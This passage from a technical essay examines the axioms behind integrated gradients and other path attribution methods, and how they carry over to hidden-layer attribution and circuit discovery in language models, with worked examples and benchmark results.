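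Take a path that runs once around the unit square, through (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), and then follows the diagonal to (1, 1). For F = x1·x2, each stretch contributes the following:

| Stretch | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) to (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) to (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal to (1, 1) | ½ | ½ |
| Total | −½ | 3/2 |

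This method satisfies all four axioms for smooth functions, for the same reasons as integrated gradients, but it is not an average over monotone paths. Raising either feature never lowers x1·x2 on the square, so every monotone path, and every average over such paths, gives both features attributions of at least zero, whereas the loop method gives an attribution of −½.

Adding sensitivity(a) to the list does not exclude the loop. For other baselines and inputs, one can stretch the path to fit the rectangle between them. A feature with the same value at both ends then stays constant along the path and gets zero attribution. If only one feature differs, completeness therefore gives it the whole change in output, so sensitivity(a) holds.

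For functions with a gradient, Lundstrom and colleagues prove that under two of the four axioms, linearity and dummy, the attribution of feature i depends only on the baseline, the input and the slope ∂F/∂x_i. If two models have the same slope in x_i everywhere, their difference does not depend on x_i. Dummy then gives feature i zero attribution for the difference, so by linearity its attribution is the same in both models.

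Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured that the methods with these four axioms are exactly the averages of path methods, with loops allowed, as long as the path lengths have an upper limit. The limit is necessary because without it the average attribution can be infinite. For x1·x2, a path that circles the square n times clockwise before taking the diagonal gives x1 an attribution of n + ½. If the path makes 2 circuits with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on, each of these infinitely many cases adds at least 1 to the average.

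The conjecture was left open, but there is a simple counterexample for smooth models. It modifies integrated gradients by adding the mixed derivative ∂²F/∂x1∂x2 at the baseline to the attribution of x1 and subtracting it from that of x2. The two changes cancel in the sum, so completeness holds. Linearity holds because the mixed derivative is linear in F, and dummy holds because the mixed derivative is zero if F does not depend on one of the two features.

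This method is not an average of paths of limited length. The slopes of F = sin(k·x1)·sin(k·x2)/k always lie between −1 and 1, so a path of length L can attribute at most L to a feature. But the mixed derivative at (0, 0) is k, which can be arbitrarily large. This example does not settle the conjecture for networks with kinks, where the mixed derivative may not exist.

### What symmetry forces and what it leaves open

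The 2017 proof of the second claim starts with a path that is not straight and a stretch of it where one feature is ahead of another. It then defines a symmetric function that changes only on that stretch, so the two features get different attributions. Symmetry preservation applies only when the two features have equal baseline values and equal input values, so the proof uses a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. It does not cover other endpoints. Lerma and Lucas also noticed that the function has two conflicting definitions where one feature is low and the other is high.

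A path method needs a path for every pair of baseline and input. It can take the straight line wherever the axiom applies and a curve elsewhere. Lerma and Lucas made this argument in 2021, but the path they printed is not monotone for all endpoints, as they intended. From (0, 0) to (1, 0.1), for example, x2 first falls to about −0.16. For features between 0 and 1, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn gave a better example in 2025:

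γ_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i − x'_i) · t^((x_i − x'_i)²)

Each feature moves from its baseline value to its input value without reversing direction, on a schedule that depends on the distance between the two values. Two features with the same baseline and input values follow the same schedule, so they stay equal along the whole path and receive equal attributions if the function is symmetric in them.

On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), x1 = t and x2 = 0.5·t^0.25, so x2 covers most of its distance early. For F = x1·x2, the attribution of x1 is the integral of 0.5·t^0.25 from 0 to 1, which is 0.4. That leaves 0.1 of the total 0.5 for x2. Integrated gradients gives each input 0.25.

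Lerma and Lucas proved that if two features start at the same value and end at the same value, a strictly monotone path that preserves symmetry must keep them equal all the way. With a black baseline, all pixels of the same final brightness have to brighten together, but bright pixels and dim pixels can follow different schedules. The symmetry axiom forces a straight line only if all the pixels that change end at the same brightness.

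Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger axiom, which requires that if F is symmetric in two features, swapping their values in both the input and the baseline swaps their attributions. The straight line isn't the only path that satisfies this axiom either. The path above does too, because it uses the same formula for every feature.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which proposes a different path, repeats the claim that other paths keep the 2017 axioms except possibly symmetry. But sensitivity(a) can fail on a path that moves a feature and then moves it back. Linearity can also fail if a method uses the model to choose the path, because the models F, G and F + G may each get a different path.

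### Two more uniqueness claims

Two papers from 2020 made similar claims using affine scale invariance. This axiom concerns a change of unit or zero point that replaces the value x_i of a feature by c·x_i + d, where c is not zero. If T denotes this conversion, the axiom requires

A(x, x', F) = A(T(x), T(x'), F∘T⁻¹)

where A stands for the attributions, and F∘T⁻¹ is the model that converts the feature back before applying F.

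Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, claimed that only path methods satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and affine scale invariance. Lundstrom and colleagues use the loop as a counterexample. If one stretches the same loop to fit every rectangle, a change of unit stretches the path along with the features, and the attributions stay the same. The claim therefore fails if, as before, "path methods" means averages of monotone path methods.

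Sundararajan and Najmi claimed that integrated gradients is the only method with linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, proportionality and symmetry preservation. Their argument reduces every attribution problem to two cost-sharing problems:

1. Affine scale invariance moves the baseline to zero and makes every input value positive or zero.
2. Adding a steep enough linear function to F gives a function that never decreases.
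3. By linearity, the attributions of F are those of the new function minus those of the linear one, and both of these functions are possible cost functions.

The cost-sharing theorems would then apply, except that they also assume nonnegative shares, which nothing on the list guarantees. With a single feature, the rule "attribute F(x') − F(x)" satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance, but it gives −1 for F(x) = x with baseline 0 and input 1. The printed list also omits completeness, so doubling every integrated gradients attribution produces another method that satisfies the list. Sundararajan and Najmi used the same reduction to claim uniqueness for the baseline Shapley value, so that proof has the same gap.

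### Non-decreasing positivity

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired these arguments in 2022 by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It says that if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output, then no attribution may be negative, since a negative attribution would blame a feature for lowering the output. The loop and the method with the mixed derivative both violate this axiom on x1·x2, where the loop gives an attribution of −½ and the other method gives (3/2, −½).

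They proved that for smooth models, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods. As in Friedman's theorem, the probabilities of the paths may depend on the baseline and the input but not on the model. The main steps of the proof are:

1. Only the model's behaviour in the box between baseline and input matters. If G and H agree there, G − H and H − G are both constant in the box. The axiom therefore gives both of them nonnegative attributions, and by linearity these must be zero.
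2. Shifting and reflecting the features moves the baseline to zero and makes all the input values positive or zero.
3. Adding a steep enough linear function gives a model that never decreases, to which Friedman's theorem applies.
4. Subtracting the linear function again gives the result for F. Completeness and dummy already determine the attributions of a linear function, so this step leaves no choice.

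For example, F = −x1·x2 falls from 0 to −1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Adding x1 + x2 gives a function with slopes 1 − x2 and 1 − x1, which are never negative in the unit square. Integrating these slopes along the diagonal gives attributions of (½, ½). Subtracting the attributions of x1 + x2, which are (1, 1), leaves (−½, −½) for F.

Few networks are non-decreasing in every pixel, so the axiom rarely applies to a network directly. It usually has an effect only in combination with linearity, as in this example. It also provides a kind of continuity, because a feature whose slope is small everywhere must get a small attribution. The method with the mixed derivative fails because it violates this requirement.

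For networks with kinks, Lundstrom and colleagues approximate the slope in x_i from below with the slopes of smooth functions. The difference between the network and each approximation never falls as feature i moves towards its input value, so the axiom requires the feature's attribution to be at least as large for the network as for the approximation. Approximations from above give the opposite inequality. In the limit, the network's attributions equal the average over the same paths as for smooth models, provided that almost none of those paths spends time on a kink.

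### Fixing the rule or fixing the path

The 2022 theorem doesn't determine which monotone paths to use, or with what probabilities. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, separate the choice of path from how to divide the credit along it. They prove that for a single fixed path, the path integral is the only rule that satisfies their axioms. These include completeness, linearity, a version of dummy, and a requirement that each feature's attribution depend only on the model's slope in that feature times the feature's speed along the path.

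The proof relies heavily on the last requirement. It needs a second model in which feature i's slope times speed matches that in the first model at every moment, and this product is zero for every other feature. By Dummy, the other features then get zero attribution, so feature i gets the whole change in output, which is its path integral.

Zhang and colleagues note that such a model need not exist if the path crosses itself. For example, over one loop around the square, x1 contributes −1 to x1·x2 and x2 contributes +1. A model with only the contribution of x1 would have to be 1 lower at the end of the loop than at the start, which is impossible because the start and end are the same point.

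Zhang and colleagues choose the path by looking for the flow that turns random reference inputs into realistic data with the least total movement. Under ideal conditions, every input travels along a straight line in this flow. The method is then integrated gradients with a different baseline for each input, so choosing a path becomes choosing a baseline. In practice, they approximate the flow with a neural network.

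### Symmetry and affine scale invariance

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn instead use axioms to choose the path. In 2025 they proved four theorems, each of which singles out integrated gradients. The first, which is closest to the 2017 argument, is that among monotone path methods that use a single path for each pair of endpoints, only integrated gradients satisfies both symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance.

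Under affine scale invariance, the path has the same shape for all endpoints. If every feature differs between the baseline and the input, one can choose units and zero points that make the baseline (0, …, 0) and the input (1, …, 1). Every other path is therefore a shifted and stretched copy of the path between these two points.

The path with t^((x_i − x'_i)²) violates this. In the example with input (1, 0.5), recording x2 in units half as large turns the input into (1, 1) and the model into x1·x2/2. Both features now follow the same schedule, and the attributions change from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.25, 0.25), even though the predictions are the same.

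Symmetry then determines the template, because on it all features start at 0 and end at 1. If the template left the diagonal, x1·x2 would often get unequal attributions, but not always. For example, the path through (0, 0), (½, 0), (½, ½), (½, 1) and (1, 1) is below the diagonal at first and above it later, and it gives (½, ½) for x1·x2. The proof therefore uses a product that stops changing outside one stretch of the path. On this path, min(x1·x2, ¼) changes only between (½, 0) and (½, ½), where only x2 moves, so its attributions are (0, ¼). These are unequal although the function is symmetric, so the path violates the axiom. The template must therefore be the diagonal, and stretching the diagonal gives a straight line.

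Both axioms are easy to accept for models, but the assumption of a single path is harder to defend. The baseline Shapley value also satisfies both axioms, and only this assumption rules it out. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the assumption on the grounds that a single path takes less computation. That is a practical advantage, but it gives no reason to think the attributions are right.

### Proportionality

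The second theorem covers all methods that compare an input with a baseline, not just path methods. Among these, only integrated gradients satisfies linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Proportionality means that the attributions are proportional to the feature values when the baseline is zero and F depends only on the sum of the features.

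Sundararajan and Najmi give the example (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), where the output is 216. Integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1. The baseline Shapley value gives 170 and 46, so it violates the axiom.

Few models depend on a plain sum, but affine scale invariance extends the rule to weighted sums, because a change of unit can absorb the weights. Linearity then extends it to other functions. For example,

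6·x1²·x2 = (x1 + x2)³ − (x1 − x2)³ − 2·x2³

The second term becomes a function of a plain sum if one records x2 with the opposite sign. At (2, 3), the terms have the following attributions:

| Term | Value | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x1 + x2)³ | 125 | 50 | 75 |
| −(x1 − x2)³ | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| −2·x2³ | −54 | 0 | −54 |
| Total | 72 | 48 | 24 |

Dividing by 6 gives 8 and 4, the integrated gradients attributions for x1²·x2. The same approach works for every polynomial, and non-decreasing positivity provides the continuity needed to extend the result to other smooth functions. The published proof is shorter. It starts from Friedman and Moulin's theorem that proportionality and affine scale invariance determine the cost shares, then adds and subtracts a linear function as before.

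Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems at first to suit cost sharing better than machine learning. If several people invest in the same fund, each should receive a return proportional to the dollars they invested, but model inputs such as pixels and blood tests are not amounts of one good. The axiom is more plausible for a model such as logistic regression, which applies the sigmoid to a weighted sum. For such a model, the axiom requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its weight times its value, as it would be for the sum itself. But when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, this rule can give very large attributions of opposite sign, such as the 10 and −9 in the earlier threshold example.

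### Symmetric monotonicity

The third theorem uses an axiom called symmetric monotonicity, which compares features' attributions per unit of change, A_i/(x_i − x'_i). If the slope of F in feature i is at most the slope of G in feature j at every point between baseline and input, then feature i must receive no more per unit under F than feature j does under G. The axiom also requires that a feature that does not change receives zero. For analytic functions, only integrated gradients satisfies symmetric monotonicity together with completeness, dummy and linearity.

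The proof, which follows Young's from 1985, applies the axiom to pairs of functions with equal slopes. Such a pair must have equal attributions per unit, since each slope is at most the other. For x1²·x2 at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, this takes three steps:

1. The function x2³/3 depends only on x2 and has the value 9, so x2 gets 9, or 3 per unit.
2. The slope of x1·x2² in x1 is x2², which is also the slope of x2³/3 in x2. So x1 gets 3 per unit, or 6. The total is 18, which leaves 12 for x2, or 4 per unit.
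3. The slope of x1²·x2 in x1 is 2·x1·x2, which is also the slope of x1·x2² in x2. So x1 gets 4 per unit, or 8. The total is 12, which leaves 4 for x2.

Each step replaces a power of x1 with a power of x2 until only x2 is left, and this works for any product of powers. Linearity then extends the result to all polynomials. For other functions, polynomials with slightly smaller and slightly larger slopes bound the attribution from both sides.

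The axiom is based on the attractive idea that a feature with a steeper slope everywhere should not get less attribution. If it compared a feature only with itself in two models, every average of monotone paths would satisfy it, because such a method averages the feature's slope with nonnegative weights. Comparing different features excludes the other methods because it requires every feature's slope to have the same weight at each point. On a single path, this means that all features cover the same fraction of their distance at the same time.

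The baseline Shapley value fails this comparison. At (2, 3), it gives x1 a credit of 9, half of the total for x1·x2², or 4.5 per unit. It gives x2 only 3 per unit for x2³/3, although the slope of x1·x2² in x1 equals the slope of x2³/3 in x2 everywhere. Someone who thinks features deserve equal credit whenever the output needs both has no reason to accept the axiom.

### Products of powers

The fourth theorem starts from a rule for monomials, which here are products of powers of the features' distances from the baseline, such as (x1 − x'1)²·(x2 − x'2). The rule divides a monomial's value among the features in proportion to their exponents.

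Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate the rule with x1^100·x2 at (2, 2) and a zero baseline, where the output is 2^101. The exponents add up to 101, so x1 gets 100/101 of the output and x2 gets 1/101. Integrated gradients gives the same result. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, where t goes from 0 to 1, a monomial with total degree k grows as t^k. For a feature with exponent m, the slope multiplied by the feature's distance from the baseline is m·t^(k−1) times the final value. The average of t^(k−1) is 1/k, so the feature's share is m/k.

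The baseline Shapley value gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call this naive, given the structure of the function. Raising x1 by 1% multiplies the output by about 2.7, while raising x2 by 1% increases it by 1%. But setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, so in that sense both are equally necessary. The exponent rule also ignores the sizes of the features, so its shares are the same at (2, 2) as at (0.01, 1000).

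An earlier paper, *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023), showed why this one disagreement matters so much. It decomposes a model into pure interactions, called synergies, one for each group of features, and describes attribution methods by how they distribute each synergy among the group's features. If a gradient-based method meets a continuity condition, its treatment of monomials completely determines its attributions for analytic functions.

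This condition concerns Taylor polynomials, which approximate F by sums of monomials. As one adds terms, the attributions of the polynomials must approach those of F. Together with linearity, the exponent rule and this condition leave only integrated gradients. (The 2025 theorem leaves linearity out of its statement, but the paper's summary table includes it, and it is needed to add up the monomials.)

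The condition is too strong for many networks. The paper assumes that the Taylor polynomials of an analytic function always converge throughout the input range, but those of the sigmoid at 0 converge only for inputs between about −3.14 and 3.14. For σ(x) with baseline 0 and input 4, the integrated gradients attribution is 0.482. The Taylor polynomials of degree 1, 3, 5 and 7 give 1, −0.33, 1.80 and −1.65, and the swings keep growing with the degree. Integrated gradients therefore violates the condition here, so the theorem needs functions whose Taylor series converges all the way to the input. Polynomials whose slopes approximate those of F uniformly, as in the proof for symmetric monotonicity, could avoid the problem.

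### Which models the theorems cover

None of these theorems lists implementation invariance as an axiom, because Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define an attribution method as a rule applied to the function F, not to the network that computes it. Methods such as DeepLIFT fall outside that definition.

The theorems also apply only where integrated gradients is defined. It is undefined for max(x1, x2) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the function has no gradient along the straight path between those points. The theorems also don't cover discontinuous models. In these cases, the axioms may allow other methods or none.

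For the theorems that require completeness, it is not quite enough to assume that integrated gradients is defined. It is defined for the earlier example of the median but violates completeness there. Requiring the path to spend no time on kinks excludes this case.

In the table, "with kinks" means networks built from ReLU, max and analytic layers, under that requirement. In the first row, the requirement applies to almost all the paths in the average.

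| Axioms | Methods considered | What remains | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity, completeness, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | All methods with a baseline | Averages of monotone path methods | Smooth, and with kinks |
| Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | Monotone path methods with a single path | Integrated gradients | Analytic, and with kinks |
| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | All methods with a baseline | Integrated gradients | Analytic, and with kinks |
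| Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | All methods with a baseline | Integrated gradients | Analytic |
| The same four, plus non-decreasing positivity or with small steps in place of slopes | All methods with a baseline | Integrated gradients | Analytic, and with kinks |
| Linearity, exponent rule for monomials, Taylor continuity | All methods with a baseline | Integrated gradients | Analytic, if the Taylor series converges up to the input |

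## Applying the axioms to hidden layers

Researchers now often attribute an output to parts inside a network, such as neurons, layers or features that a second model has learned to extract from a layer. To do so, they write the network as F(x) = G(H(x)), where H computes the values of a hidden layer and G computes the output from those values. They then apply integrated gradients to G, with the hidden units as its inputs and H(x'), the hidden values at the baseline input x', as its baseline.

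This leaves the choice of path open. As the input moves along the straight line from x' to x, the hidden values usually follow a curve from H(x') to H(x). One can integrate the gradients along that curve or along the straight line between its ends.

### Conductance and the straight line

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) defines conductance, the part of the integrated gradients attribution that flows through a hidden unit. It is measured along the curve that the hidden activations trace as the input moves along the path from the baseline. By the chain rule, the slope of F in each input feature is a sum with one term per hidden unit. Conductance keeps the term for one unit, integrates it along the path and adds up the results over all input features.

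This was slow to compute until Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that it equals

∫₀¹ ∂G/∂H_j(H(γ(t))) · dH_j(γ(t))/dt dt

where γ(t) is the straight line between the inputs. This is the formula for a path method, with the hidden curve as its path. At each step along the line, a program multiplies the slope in the hidden unit by the change in that unit's value since the last step, and then adds up the products.

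Suppose a network has one input x, computes the hidden values u = x and v = x², and outputs u·v. As x goes from 0 to 1, so do both hidden values and the output, and the hidden values follow the curve (t, t²). Along this curve, the output's slope with respect to u is t², so u's attribution is the integral of t², which is ⅓. The slope with respect to v is t, and v rises at the rate 2t, so v's attribution is the integral of 2t², which is ⅔. Along a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each hidden value's attribution is ½. Both pairs of attributions add up to 1.

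Completeness holds for both constructions under the same smoothness conditions, as long as every route from input to output passes through the scored layer. Many networks have skip connections, which can break this condition by carrying values around the layer. If a network outputs x + h(x) and we score only the unit h, the score leaves out the change in x.

### Which axioms carry over

The table applies the axioms to the hidden units of smooth networks without skip connections.

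| Axiom | Conductance | Straight line between hidden values |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | yes | yes |
| Linearity in G | yes | yes |
| Dummy | yes | yes |
| Affine scale invariance | yes | yes |
| Symmetry preservation | no | yes |
| Sensitivity(a) | no | yes |
| Non-decreasing positivity | no | yes |
| Implementation invariance | only for a fixed H | only for a fixed H |

The linearity and dummy axioms hold because neither path depends on G. Conductance fails symmetry preservation in the example above. The function u·v is symmetric in its two units, and both go from 0 to 1, but they receive attributions of ⅓ and ⅔.

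The other two failures occur because the hidden curve can turn back, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out. Let u = x and v = x(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 1, v rises from 0 to ¼ and returns to 0. For the output u·v, conductance gives 1/6 to u and −1/6 to v. Raising u never lowers the output between the hidden endpoints (0, 0) and (1, 0), so non-decreasing positivity rules out v's negative score. For the output u − 6·u·v, conductance gives 0 to u and 1 to v. Sensitivity(a) fails because only u differs between the endpoints and the output changes from 0 to 1, but u gets a score of 0.

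Implementation invariance is weaker here because the split into H and G is part of the implementation. Shrikumar and colleagues describe conductance as implementation invariant, but this holds only for different ways of computing G from the same hidden values. If the network with u = x and v = x² outputs u³ instead of u·v, it still computes x³, but v now gets 0 under both constructions because G no longer depends on it. This difference is useful to someone who wants to know how the network works.

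The two equivalent networks f and g from the section on the 2017 axioms show a less welcome one. Each has one hidden unit for x1 and one for x2. At the input (3, 1) with a zero baseline, the hidden units get these scores:

| Method | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Straight line between hidden values | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

Conductance gives the same scores for both networks because each hidden unit depends on only one input and receives that input's integrated gradients score. The straight-line path gives different scores for the two networks, the same kind of disagreement that counted against DeepLIFT in 2017. Neither construction predicts the effect of editing a hidden unit. At (3, 0), both give the unit that depends on x1 a score of 2 in both networks, but halving that unit's value affects f more than g, as an earlier section showed.

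Conductance also doesn't depend on the scale on which a unit stores a quantity. If the second unit stores x instead of x² and the next layer squares it, conductance still gives (⅓, ⅔), while the attributions along the straight-line path change from (½, ½) to (⅓, ⅔).

### Tests of conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues support conductance with experiments rather than claiming that the axioms single it out. On 100 photographs, they removed filters (groups of units that apply the same pattern detector across an image) from an image classifier in order of conductance. The prediction changed after they had removed an average of 3.7 filters. They compared conductance with internal influence, which averages a unit's slope without multiplying by the change in its value. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five photographs.

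The drop in score from removing a single filter correlated with conductance at 0.79 and with gradient times activation at 0.92. The paper attributes the difference to the test, since removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient. In another test, simple classifiers had to tell five kinds of image apart using only five filters. They were right 69% of the time with filters chosen by conductance and 57% with filters chosen by gradient times activation.

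Shrikumar and colleagues tested a network that recognises handwritten digits. They took the 10% of units that had changed most from their baseline values, reset them to baseline, and compared the resulting change in output with the sum of those units' scores. In the second layer, the average error was 256 for conductance, 255 for the gradient times the change in the unit, and 146 for DeepLIFT with its default rules. Completeness guarantees zero error only when one resets every unit in the layer.

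Lundstrom and colleagues restricted conductance to part of an image by summing the flow from selected pixels only. In a photograph with two traffic lights, they removed the 1% of units in one layer that scored highest for the light on the right. The network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the input attributions moved to the light on the left.

### The argument from coordinates

One can describe a hidden layer's values with different axes, for example by recording the sum and difference of u and v instead of u and v themselves, and adjusting the next layer to match. *Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues from this that the straight line is the right path between layers.

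The post starts with implementation invariance, completeness, dummy and linearity. It adds a requirement for the case where one axis points directly from the baseline to the activation vector, the list of the layer's values. That axis must get the whole attribution and the perpendicular axes nothing, because the perpendicular components are inactive at this data point and so cannot influence anything. The proof has two steps:

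1. By Friedman's theorem, the four axioms leave only averages of monotone path methods.
2. Let z1 be the distance travelled towards the activation vector, and z2, z3 and so on the distances from the straight line. The function z1·exp(−z2² − z3² − …) falls when a path leaves the line and rises when it returns. A monotone path returns at a larger z1 than it left, so the rise is greater than the fall, and the perpendicular directions get a positive total. Only the straight line gives them zero.

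The first step has the gap described in the previous section, so it needs non-decreasing positivity or a similar axiom.

The second step assumes that a method keeps the same curve when we change the axes, but this is not part of the requirement. If we apply a method afresh in the new axes, the baseline and the activation vector differ in only one coordinate. Every monotone path method and the baseline Shapley value then give that coordinate the whole attribution.

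The output (u + v)·(u − v)² is zero at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). Only the sum u + v differs between these points, so baseline Shapley, reapplied with the sum and the difference u − v as coordinates, gives both coordinates zero. Keeping the paths along the edges of the original square instead gives the sum ⅔ and the difference −⅔. The argument therefore singles out the straight line only among methods that fix a path, or an average of paths, independently of the axes.

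Conductance also follows a curve that does not depend on the choice of axes, because the input determines it. It can still violate the requirement, since perpendicular components may be nonzero partway along the curve even if they are zero at the end. The choice between the two constructions depends on whether those intermediate values should count.

In some layers, certain axes are better than others. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons inside a language model's MLP blocks have special axes because each neuron passes through its own nonlinearity. The outputs of those blocks have no such axes. In their experiments, circuits built from the neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs.

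Apollo Research acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose the baseline. Average activations are inconsistent as baselines across layers. For example, if a unit is −1 on half the data and 1 on the other half, its average is 0, but its square averages 1. A zero baseline can also be inconsistent, because a sigmoid unit outputs ½ when its input is zero.

In the comments, one sceptic sees no reason to care about the slope at the baseline and rejects completeness as a goal, an objection that the next section takes up. Another commenter asks whether replacing a unit with its baseline value would be faster. It is faster for a single connection, but measuring every connection's effect on the final output takes about d² runs for two layers of d units, while integrated gradients needs d runs per step. With 1,000 units and ten steps, replacement takes a million runs and integrated gradients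 takes 10,000. This advantage disappears if only the effects on the next layer's values matter, because a single run then shows one unit's effect on every unit in that layer.

A third comment warns that averaging over a dataset hides behaviour specific to particular cases. The reply is that for a single data point, the most relevant direction is always that of the activation vector itself, so finding directions that the network reuses takes many data points. The post combines the attributions from these points by taking their root mean square, which stops positive and negative values from cancelling, but the results no longer satisfy completeness.

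### Finding circuits in language models

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces a model's behaviour on a task. To test a connection, called an edge, researchers run the model on a clean input such as "The keys on the cabinet". They then replace the value carried by that edge with its value for a corrupted input, "The key on the cabinet", and measure the effect on the model's preference for "are" over "is". Testing every edge with this procedure, called activation patching, is slow because even GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 32,491 edges.

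Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once by multiplying the change in each edge's value by the slope at the clean input, so it misses edges whose effect has saturated. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG, which averages the slope over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean one. Researchers have since used EAP-IG to study what fine-tuning changes in a model (*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, 2025) and why models express too much confidence (*Wired for Overconfidence*, 2026).

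EAP-IG does not satisfy all the axioms of integrated gradients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the formula for whole components, which multiplies a component's total change by its average slope along the input path. In the example with u = x and v = x², both total changes are 1 and the average slopes are ⅓ and ½, so the scores add up to ⅚, although the output changes by 1. Conductance multiplies each slope by the change at that step, which would avoid this error without any extra gradients. Arora and colleagues call the EAP-IG version a misspecified path integral that works as an approximation if the component changes at a fairly steady rate.

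*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, states that EAP-IG satisfies completeness, but it describes a different method, EAP-IG-activations, which follows a straight line between activations. This variant changes one layer's activations at a time and needs a separate set of runs for each layer. Because skip connections carry information around the layer, that layer's scores add up to the effect of patching it alone.

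Hanna and colleagues compared the faithfulness of circuits found by different methods on six tasks. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains after corrupting every edge outside the circuit. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were useless until they contained 1,000 edges. But on a task about who receives an object, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from activation patching exceeded 0.8.

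EAP-IG needed only five steps, far fewer than the 2017 paper recommended. Averaging the slopes at only the clean and corrupted inputs did about as well on every task except subject–verb agreement. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from measuring slopes at inputs other than the clean one, rather than from computing the integral accurately.

### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark from four language models and four kinds of task, including arithmetic and science questions. For each method, they built circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges and plotted faithfulness against size. They computed two scores from this curve. CPR is the area under the curve (higher is better), and it can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that hurt performance. CMD is the area between the curve and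 1 (lower is better). They also trained a small model with a known circuit and scored how well each method ranked that circuit's edges above the rest, with 1 being perfect.

The table averages CPR and CMD over 11 combinations of model and task.

| Method | CPR | CMD | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, path between activations | 1.30 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
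| Random scores | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

The input version is clearly best on CPR, but it barely beats plain EAP on CMD and does slightly worse on the known circuit. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises CMD for penalising methods that correctly identify components that lower performance. Comparison with the known circuit avoids this problem but covers only one small model.

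*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to remove, which raised GPT-2's CPR from 1.85 to 2.43 on the task about who receives an object. Another team found that EAP-IG can give the same edge a positive score on some examples and a negative score on others. Filtering out such edges and using a better selection procedure raised Llama 3.1's CPR on that task from 2.08 to 2.39 but lowered Gemma 2's from 3.20 to 3.01.

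EAP-IG also did well in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), a study of how a number in the prompt pulls a model's answer towards it. It beat EAP in seven of eight comparisons. Its CPR stayed above 0.91 for models trained to follow instructions, while EAP's fell as low as 0.84.

Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP than with integrated gradients. RelP freezes the network's nonlinear parts at their current values and takes a single gradient. They chose neurons in Llama 3.1 using 300 pairs of sentences about subject–verb agreement and tested the circuits on 40 others. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. Integrated gradients needed more neurons and ten times as many backward passes. On the MIB tasks for Llama 3.1, RelP and plain EAP both had an average CMD of 0.08, compared with 0.10 for EAP-IG.

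RelP borrows rules from LRP, so its scores depend on how the network computes its output. Arora and colleagues prove that it satisfies completeness, but only for a zero baseline. For the nonlinearity x·σ(x), which Llama uses, the output rises by 1.03 from x = 1 to x = 2, but RelP attributes 0.88 because it freezes σ at its value for x = 2.

The corrupted input acts as the baseline in these methods, so it also affects which circuit they find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that different ways of corrupting a model's activations may yield different circuits for the same task. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP and EAP-IG need a corrupted input that lines up with the clean one. Such an input is easy to produce for templated sentences but much harder to produce for ordinary text.

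## What satisfying the axioms says about an explanation

People usually look at an attribution because they have a question about the model. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would change the decision, and a hospital may want to know whether a network that reads X-rays relies on a watermark. None of the axioms concerns such questions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that for flexible models, methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy can do no better in the worst case than guessing at the answers. The theorems cover integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method that averages baseline Shapley values over baselines drawn from the training data.

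### Opposite behaviour with the same attribution

If a model has only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to be F(x) − F(x'). The table compares five such models at the input 1, with a baseline of 0.

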